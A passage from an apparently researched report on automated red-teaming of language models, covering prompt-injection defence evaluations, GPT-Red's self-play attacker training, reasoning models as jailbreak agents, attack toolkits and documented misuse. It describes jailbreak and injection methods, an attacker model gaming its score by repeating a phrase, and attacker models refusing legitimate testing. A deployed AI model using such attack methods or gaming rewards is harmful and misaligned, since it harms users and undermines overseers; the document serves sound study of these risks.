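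Nasr and colleagues explain why good scores on static tests often mean little. Many defences learn from examples of attacks, so they tend to do well on similar examples. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, but an attacker deliberately looks for unfamiliar ones. Testing with a published attack such as GCG or TAP, unchanged and on a small budget, has much the same weakness, because its designers did not have the new defence in mind.

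One working attack is enough to prove that a defence can fail, but a defence that survives a thousand attacks may only have faced a weak attacker. The researchers therefore advise developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, and to treat being unable to break them as the best result available.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot, one of them undefended, whose system prompt held three secrets. The attacker was also a genetic search, which sent ten prompts per round. After 25 rounds, or 250 prompts, it had fully broken only the undefended chatbot. When the search was allowed to run for up to 500 rounds, it broke five more configurations, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Each time, the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped. A search limited to 800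 queries, as in Nasr and colleagues' study, would have missed three of these five.

Deep and colleagues also report that a filter on the chatbot's replies held for 15,000 attacks, and they conclude that only rules in ordinary program code can be trusted. But the filter could hardly fail, because it blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only when it found such text in the reply. With all the other defences combined, the chatbot leaked a few fragments of its instructions but none of the secrets over 5,000 attacks, which is better than the paper's abstract suggests. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its tools.

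There are also reasons not to judge every defence by the strongest possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much effort that would take. When attacking a filter, the search also received its confidence score, which a real attacker may never see. Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter is worth having if it stops casual attackers. A provider that watches for repeated failures may also block an attacker long before the 800th query.

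### Five hundred people against one search

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Two of the researchers, from the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, organised it. The 40 challenges were based on AgentDojo and used ten models and five defences. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, then watched its reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

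A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep refining an attack after it had worked.

Contestants beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare them directly with the genetic search.

| Attacker | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
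| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Genetic search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Two other contestants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The best individual solved about two more scenarios than the search, so much of the crowd's lead came from its size. A scenario counted as solved if any contestant solved it, while the search had one run. With three runs per scenario, and if the runs were independent, the search would have solved

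$$1 - (1 - 0.69)^3 = 97\%$$

of the scenarios. The real figure would be lower, because the scenarios that defeated the first run were probably the hardest. Nasr and colleagues agree that restarts would have helped a great deal, since the results varied widely between runs.

They also report that people needed fewer queries than the search, and that the best contestant used as few as 50. This figure seems to include only the queries of the person who succeeded. If 100 people had each sent 50 queries to a scenario, they would have used 5,000 in total. People would still have found attacks that the search missed, but not with fewer queries.

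The success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. The researchers ran each challenge with and without its defence on six models, which gives 30 pairs. In 17 of them, the rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. This is probably because people used what they had learned in the other challenge, or kept submitting shorter versions of prompts that already worked, rather than because the defences helped them.

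A few pairs show a rate of 0.0%, although the contestants are said to have beaten every challenge. Either the successes were too rare to show after rounding, or the difference comes from the rules, since the contest required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while the headline result counted only the attacker's.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

The genetic search used a general-purpose model that nobody had trained for the job. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe what happened when OpenAI trained one on a large scale. They used self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models learn by competing. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

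1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one email or web page.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. These earn nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
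5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, it tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model had done in 2022. With many defenders, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. When an early version was trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the other eight.

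GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, making it the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red also searches when it attacks. It has a command line and a tool that runs the defender on a draft attack and returns the defender's actions, comments from judge models and, often, the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It can write a program that tests many variants at once, or branch from a promising draft as TAP does. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack over a series of queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially with many queries.

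### Where the human figure comes from

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the setting of a public contest and used GPT-5.1 as the target. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The human attacks came from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

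Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 50 most active users, a skilled group, accounted for about 88% of the activity.

The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the crowd solved. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and their collection includes 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for the final wave. The two main waves had 37 scenarios between them, so the crowd solved at least 35% of the scenarios it faced with GPT-5.1. If the final wave had about half of the 37, the crowd solved at least about 70%, which is not far below GPT-Red's 84%.

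Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average attack success rate. They may have calculated it by rerunning the collected human attacks on GPT-5.1. If so, most of those attacks were written for another model, since only 109 of the 2,679 had originally worked on GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 itself.

There may have been other differences. Contestants attacked GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, so if OpenAI's copy had it switched on, the human attacks faced a somewhat different target. GPT-5.1 also received the fewest attempts of any model in the contest.

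### Why the result reversed

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Defence study, October 2025 | GPT-Red, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Genetic search using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no training as an attacker | Model based on GPT-5.5, trained at length as an attacker |
| Human result | Success by any contestant | Apparently an average over human attacks |
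| Targets | Models from several companies, most of them with a defence | GPT-5.1 |
| Organisers' stake | Two of them run contests for human attackers | The developer tested its own tool |

The 2025 study pooled the crowd's results, which makes people look stronger, while the GPT-Red study averaged over attacks, which makes them look weaker. Changing the measure in either study would narrow the gap considerably. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios in 2025. GPT-Red probably still beat the pooled crowd in 2026, but by much less than 71 points.

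Better models explain part of what remains. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack for each scenario without querying the target, and its success rate rose considerably once it could query GPT-5.1. In December 2025, Gray Swan reported on a study with Stanford in which purpose-built agents outperformed most human professionals at finding security flaws in a large university network. Finding such flaws is a different skill from manipulating a model, though the two overlap when an attacker has to plan, test and revise.

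Training also made a difference, as GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. In another test, both models tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, with the same tools and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained small open models to jailbreak GPT-4.1. With a single message per attack, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AdvBench requests from about 16% to 72.5%. When the model could hold a whole conversation, the rate rose from 27.5% to 90%. These models needed only a tiny fraction of GPT-Red's computing power, so the method can work at a much smaller scale. No published comparison shows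 how much the extra scale adds.

GPT-Red may also have had an advantage because it trained against other OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 was apparently not one of them, but it comes from the same family, while contestants had 13 models from nine developers to learn about. A test on Claude or Gemini, with people and GPT-Red given equal time, would be much more informative. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal, so no outside group can run this test without OpenAI's help.

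The first study was not neutral either. The organisers of the human contest were among its authors, and the researchers did not tune the genetic search's settings. With tuning, restarts and a 2026 model, the search might well have solved most of the nine scenarios it missed.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more robust. It used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each new model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. For GPT-5.6, the researchers generated a large set of prompt injections and sorted them by how often they worked. They trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

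Robustness rose on every test they ran:

- **New attacks by GPT-Red.** In the copy of the public contest, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% on GPT-5.6.
- **Direct injections.** These come from the user and try to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's.
- **The hardest direct benchmark.** GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier.
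- **Unfamiliar settings.** On kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of training, including all agentic coding, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- **Human attacks.** GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the contest collection, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success.

The last result is a static test, of the kind that Nasr and colleagues warn against. People wrote those attacks for older models and did not revise them for GPT-5.6. The first result is much stronger evidence, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks. But GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A retrained attacker would probably do better, just as a later Rainbow Teaming search found new weaknesses in a model trained on prompts from an earlier search. Wallace and colleagues expect each stronger model to produce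 a stronger attacker.

OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often. The tests left out the safeguards around OpenAI's products, so they probably overstate how often a real attacker would succeed.

The gains are mostly in prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. This may be why RedDarwin's coding agent could still jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol on every test request.

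### What people still do

In both studies, people decided what the programs should attack and what would count as success. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. Staff gave GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three on the real machine. Wallace and colleagues warn that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

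People also have to check whether a success is real. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the trained attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Their contest had an automatic grader, but human judges had to settle appeals when it made mistakes. Judging is harder when the goal is unusual. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that can work towards new goals stated in plain language. Its developers used automatic detectors to score attempts at unfamiliar goals, but concede that only specialists could say whether a given reply was harmful.

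It is less clear whether people are still better at inventing attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack. Every strategy Nasr and colleagues noticed in their genetic search was already in the literature or online. OpenAI does credit an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of prompt injection, "fake chain-of-thought". But contestants in Gray Swan's arena were using attacks of the same name by late 2025, and these had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. The published accounts don't show who found them first.

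Skilled people cost much more than a crowd. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that shows outside text to the model as an image, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $52. Gray Swan's contest paid less than $5 in prize money per success, but its successes had to be concealed from the user and the targets were different.

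The same study also pooled the attacks found by the experts and by two automated methods, then ran them all against every model, with and without the defence. It counted a scenario as broken if any of the attacks worked. A developer who wants to know whether a system is safe needs this combined figure, because a real attacker can use whichever method works.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human testers and give them full details of the defences they are attacking. They suggest that academic researchers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand before publishing it, since they know best where it might be weak, and release it in a form that others can easily attack. OpenAI likewise plans to keep human and outside red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

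## Release, reuse and misuse of automated attack tools

Anyone can download the code for GPTFuzzer and TAP, while GPT-Red is available only inside OpenAI. Those who favor secrecy worry that public attack tools will turn jailbreaking into an industry. That would require attacks to be cheap, plentiful and usable by people without skill. A method can meet one condition but not another. In 2023, for example, GCG ran without human help but took nearly two hours per request on a high-end graphics processor.

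### Cost, volume and skill

In the original studies, TAP cost less than $3 per request and GPTFuzzer about five cents. An attacker also pays for the searches that fail, so the price of a working jailbreak is

$$\text{cost per jailbreak} = \frac{\text{cost per search}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Wang and colleagues measured an 11% success rate for TAP on GPT-5.2. At $3 per search, each jailbreak would cost about $27. This is a rough estimate because the success rate and the search price come from different models, but a fraudster could easily afford that amount.

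In a test by Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, a single operator used the company's agent to run 674 attacks on Llama 4 Scout in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The agent recorded an 85% success rate, but the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and the target was a mid-sized open model from April 2025. The attacks covered only 68 goals, so each goal received about ten, many of which may have been variants of one idea. A full assessment with the same agent takes days.

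The evidence on how much skill automated attacks require is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues wrote in the TAP paper that anyone can use them without understanding language models. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build both Dreadnode's agent and an earlier Microsoft toolkit, told Help Net Security that combining attacks used to require scripting expertise and now takes less effort.

But the user still needs a model that will attack. Dheekonda has seen the agent refuse legitimate testing because the underlying model classified the goal as harmful, so his team chose Kimi. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, a guide to another toolkit, warns that the default Claude model may decline to play the attacker and tells users to pick a different one for real tests. Safety training therefore gives a little protection against misuse of the attacker as well as the target, but users who know which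 models refuse less can switch to one of them.

### Reasoning models as ready-made attackers

A reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, might make a special search algorithm unnecessary. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four of these models written instructions for jailbreaking other models and then let them work on their own. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on nine targets, in conversations of ten turns. Unlike in PAIR and TAP, the target saw the whole conversation. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

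The abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14% across all model combinations, which a reader could easily take for an average. A survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), repeats the figure without explaining it. It means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a 5 from at least one target in at least one conversation. There were 36 pairings of attacker and target, so each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. Suppose that every pairing worked on only 10% of requests and that the results were independent. All the pairings together would then succeed on

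$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{36} = 97.7\%$$

of requests. The real results were not independent, and some pairings did much better than 10%. Still, the 97% figure is no guide to how one attacker would do against one target.

The four attackers differed a great deal. The table shows the share of requests for which each attacker got a response scored 5 from at least one of the nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests jailbroken | Typical behaviour |
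|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | Stopped after a success, sometimes because it recognised the jailbreak and refused to continue |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Kept asking for more detail after a success |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Often revealed its plan, or switched to preventing the jailbreak |

Results varied even more by target. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated reply to 63 of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43, o4-mini to 24 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 2. None of the targets had a filter or a protective system prompt.

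Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become an inexpensive activity open to non-experts, and that the attacker no longer needs complex instructions. Their experiments support this only in part. The attackers did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked came out of extensive testing. They explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies, and the attackers mostly used those strategies and invented few others. The expertise came from whoever wrote the instructions, so anyone who got hold of them could use them without skill, much as people copied the DAN prompt in 2023.

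It is also unclear how much the attacker's reasoning matters. In a control experiment with ten of the requests, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, and it drew a 5 on the harm scale in only four of 900 replies. Hagendorff and colleagues infer that advanced reasoning is essential. But they tested only one non-reasoning model, and the replies it drew were more harmful on average than those drawn by Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model (0.89 against 0.55). PAIR had already jailbroken GPT-4 on nearly half of its requests without a reasoning model.

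Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for a future in which each generation of models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. This is a forecast, since their experiment did not compare successive generations. Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to attacks by models released around the same time is some evidence against it.

The study also did not compare the reasoning models with TAP or any other search. Good instructions and an off-the-shelf model are probably enough against weakly defended targets, but the method still matters against harder ones. A coding agent's revisions raised TAP's success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 14% to 92%, and GPT-Red beat the untrained GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. Training can also make up for an attacker model's small size. The survey describes "investigator" models with a billion parameters that learned by reinforcement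 learning to jailbreak much larger models.

A simple defence did well in a small test. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought harmful content. With the reminder in place, only five of the 900 replies DeepSeek-R1 drew scored 5. The researchers did not revise the attacker's instructions to get round the reminder, and they leave open whether it would make the target less helpful.

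### What researchers chose to release

Researchers who build an attack have to decide how much of it to publish, and their choices have varied widely.

| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | Paper, code and trained judge | Generated templates, except from verified academic email addresses |
| TAP (2023) | Paper, code, attacker's instructions and sample jailbreaks | Nothing substantial |
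| Reasoning-model study (2026) | Paper with a general description of the method | Attacker's instructions, harmful requests and conversations, except from researchers on request |
| GPT-Red (2026) | Paper and results | The model |

Yu and colleagues told the companies behind the commercial models about their findings before publishing GPTFuzzer. They argued that releasing the code was justified because the method was simple enough for any determined team to build something similar, and because the best human-written templates already worked so well that GPTFuzzer added little harm.

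The second reason holds for ChatGPT and Vicuna, where the best human template worked on 99% of questions. It is weaker for Llama 2, where GPTFuzzer raised the best template's success rate from 20% to 60%. Yu and colleagues presented that improvement as a main result, so they can hardly treat it as negligible.

Withholding the templates made sense because a person can paste a finished template into a chat window, whereas running the code takes an account with a model provider, some technical knowledge and up to 50,000 queries. Anyone who made that effort could still generate similar templates. The risk has declined over time, since the unmodified program succeeded on none of Ma and colleagues' requests to GPT-5.6 Luna.

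Mehrotra and colleagues argued that automated attacks reveal more serious flaws than manual ones because anyone can run them at scale. For the same reason, releasing an attack tool publicly makes large-scale misuse possible. Withholding TAP would probably have delayed misuse only briefly, though, since by their account it takes only a few more lines of code than PAIR.

Dreadnode's researchers printed some of Llama 4 Scout's harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and steps for chemical synthesis. Dheekonda confirmed to Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta beforehand. A published reply can do more direct harm than a published attack, because readers get the content without having to jailbreak a model. Telling Meta first would have given it a chance to fix later versions, though it could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

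OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that attackers can't use the malicious abilities GPT-Red learned in training. Secrecy may delay attackers for longer than it would have with TAP, because few organisations could afford a training run as large as GPT-Red's. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor classes GPT-Red as a hazard, meaning a plausible future risk that has not caused harm (OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing*).

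Secrecy also has a cost, since other companies can't use GPT-Red to test their own models.

### Attack methods in public toolkits

Few people now need to run the original research code, because open-source toolkits include the same methods. Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool) offers TAP "with minimal setup", attacks that unfold over a whole conversation, and a graphical interface for people who test by hand. Microsoft's own red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot assistants. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that other model developers also use it extensively. In April 2025, Microsoft began offering customers of its Azure cloud service an agent that runs automated attack scans on their own applications (Microsoft, 2025).

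garak, a free scanner associated with the chip company NVIDIA, has more than 190 tests, called probes. Its developers liken it to nmap, which maps the computers and services on a network, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made software exploits. The comparison fits the dual-use problem well, since both professional testers and criminals have used those programs for years.

garak also includes a version of TAP that sends stored prompts from earlier searches, which avoids the cost of running TAP's attacker and judge models. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* selects these prompts along with stored prompts from AutoDAN and GCG.

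The scan is a static test that uses stored prompts, so a new TAP search may still jailbreak a model that passes it. These prompts are also of limited use to a criminal, because a newer model may refuse them all.

Ordinary software teams are among the intended users. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), published in *Red Hat Developer*, addresses a team that has just built an internal chatbot and wants to test it on hardware it already owns.

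Promptfoo, a third toolkit, depends more on what its user knows. Its *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends at least three strategies, including a tree search named after Tree of Attacks. It also recommends describing in detail who uses the application, which data and tools it can reach, and what it must never do. Promptfoo passes this description to the attacker models, which write attacks tailored to the application. An outsider has to guess these details, which the system's owner can easily supply.

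In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and keep developing its open-source tool, which anyone can run. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI keeps its own strongest automated attacker private.

None of this shows who else uses the toolkits. Criminals don't write tutorials and customer stories as security teams do, and people can run an open-source program without its developers knowing.

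### Evidence of misuse

Criminals and spies get past models' safeguards, but public reports rarely describe them using an automated jailbreak search like GPTFuzzer or TAP. Most documented cases involve stolen access or jailbreaking by hand.

The best-known case dates from September 2025. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide (Fortune, 2025). The attackers automated most of the hacking but not the jailbreak. For the jailbreak, they split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

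Some attackers put in even less effort. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that hackers had pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini with small changes, and that Gemini had refused. This was the simplest form of static attack, and Google could have seen the same prompts.

Other groups sell access to jailbroken models. In January 2025, Microsoft sued ten members of a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing them of bypassing the protections on its Azure OpenAI service (Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025)). According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials and resold access with instructions for producing harmful content. Buyers need neither skill nor a search program, so selling jailbroken access could spread misuse further than a public copy of TAP.

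Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a larger trade in stolen account keys. Thieves collect keys that companies have left exposed in code and apps, and brokers sell them to resellers who offer cheap access to AI models. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. These crimes affect how well providers can keep attackers out, though they don't involve jailbreaks.

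Two cases in the same report come closer to automated attacks on AI systems:

- **Repeated prompt injection.** A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over its account keys. The criminal then used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small adjustments for each one.
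- **Malware that adapts to detection.** A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rewrote the malware and checked again until it passed.

In the first case, the attacker worked at industrial speed and volume but reused one successful technique, as someone might reuse a jailbreak template, and did not search for new ones. The second case includes a search that follows the same loop as TAP, with a security product in place of the judge, but its target is antivirus software, not a language model. A group that can build this loop could probably build one for jailbreaks if needed.

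Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its examples is a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to run a campaign against European political organisations for about a month. This is evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for hacking, but it doesn't show that attacking AI itself takes less skill. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is.

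Automated jailbreak searches might happen without appearing in such reports for several reasons. A provider may block a search early and see no reason to report it. An attacker can search locally on an open model, where no provider is watching, and send only the finished prompt to a commercial one. The traffic may also be hard to interpret, because an agent testing a model closely resembles one attacking it, and Help Net Security describes the tools for detecting either as underdeveloped.

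Attackers may also have little need for automated search. Many frauds require only text that looks harmless, such as a polite email, which models will usually write. Someone who wants openly harmful content can download an open model and retrain it until it stops refusing. The lack of documented misuse is therefore weak evidence that automated search tools are safe to publish, but it suggests that most criminals are not held back by a shortage of jailbreak prompts.

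### Who gains more from public tools

Dheekonda argues that the techniques are already public, so what matters is whether companies test their systems before attackers do. Defenders have an advantage because they can run the tools before releasing a system, with full knowledge of how it works, and train the next model on what they find, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

Providers of commercial models also control access. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. After uncovering an operation in 2025, Anthropic built a classifier for that type of activity and gave technical details to the authorities (Anthropic, 2025).

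Account bans for suspicious messages work better against attacks that send many queries. GPTFuzzer's thousands of queries would stand out, but TAP averaged only 22.5 queries per harmful request on GPT-4 Turbo. If a provider closed accounts after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker would need a second account for a typical TAP search, and stolen keys make extra accounts easier to get. An attacker who has already found a working prompt on another model may need to send only one message.

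The attacker also needs just one success, while a defender has to stop every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, an excellent result. If attempts were independent, 2,000 of them would still succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2000} = 63\%.$$

A provider that blocks an account after 100 attempts cuts this to about 5%. Access limits and better training therefore reinforce each other, and neither is enough alone against a persistent attacker.

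Providers can also block more requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a safety margin, so they block some harmless and low-risk requests along with dangerous ones. It gave Claude Fable 5 a larger margin than earlier models. With a larger margin, a jailbreak has to disguise a request more, but the classifier also blocks more legitimate users.

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that an attacker runs on their own computer. The developer can't limit its use, close an account or recall the copies, so an attack found next year will still work on a model downloaded today. This is a weaker reason to keep attack tools private than it seems, because a person who has the weights can also remove the safety training directly, and so has the least use for a jailbreak tool. The tools matter more against commercial models, whose providers can respond, and against applications that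 companies build on open models, where an outsider can send text but can't change the weights.

Publishing a method like TAP seems to have been reasonable on balance, because it was a small step from PAIR, companies use it to test their products, and documented misuse is scarce. The argument for publishing GPT-Red is weaker, because OpenAI's models already benefit from it and few attackers could train an equivalent soon. The case for publication depends on companies fixing what the tools find. A scan can produce hundreds of alerts, some caused by judge errors, and Help Net Security warns that it is easy to mistake having a dashboard with 232 critical findings for being secure.

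### Duties to test and protection for testers

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The duty took effect in August 2025. For models already on the market at that point, providers have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

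The Act does not prescribe TAP or any other algorithm. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which providers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 places the duty on the model's provider, so a company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model does not have it.

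The code also protects some outside testers. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate legally or technically over testing or published findings. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These promises cover only evaluators the provider has accepted, so someone who just installs garak is not protected.

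Some testers get similar access by private agreement. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. This let the institute look for weaknesses that would be hard to reach with an ordinary account.

Independent testers without such an agreement have less protection. OWASP, a nonprofit, publishes widely used software security guidelines. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) describes eight phases, from planning to repair, and stresses ethical testing, but following it doesn't give testers legal permission. The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it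 is unclear how far it covers someone looking for harmful replies rather than a conventional security flaw.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The office refused in October 2024, concluding that the obstacles they described came mostly from providers' control over their own platforms, including the power to close a tester's account.
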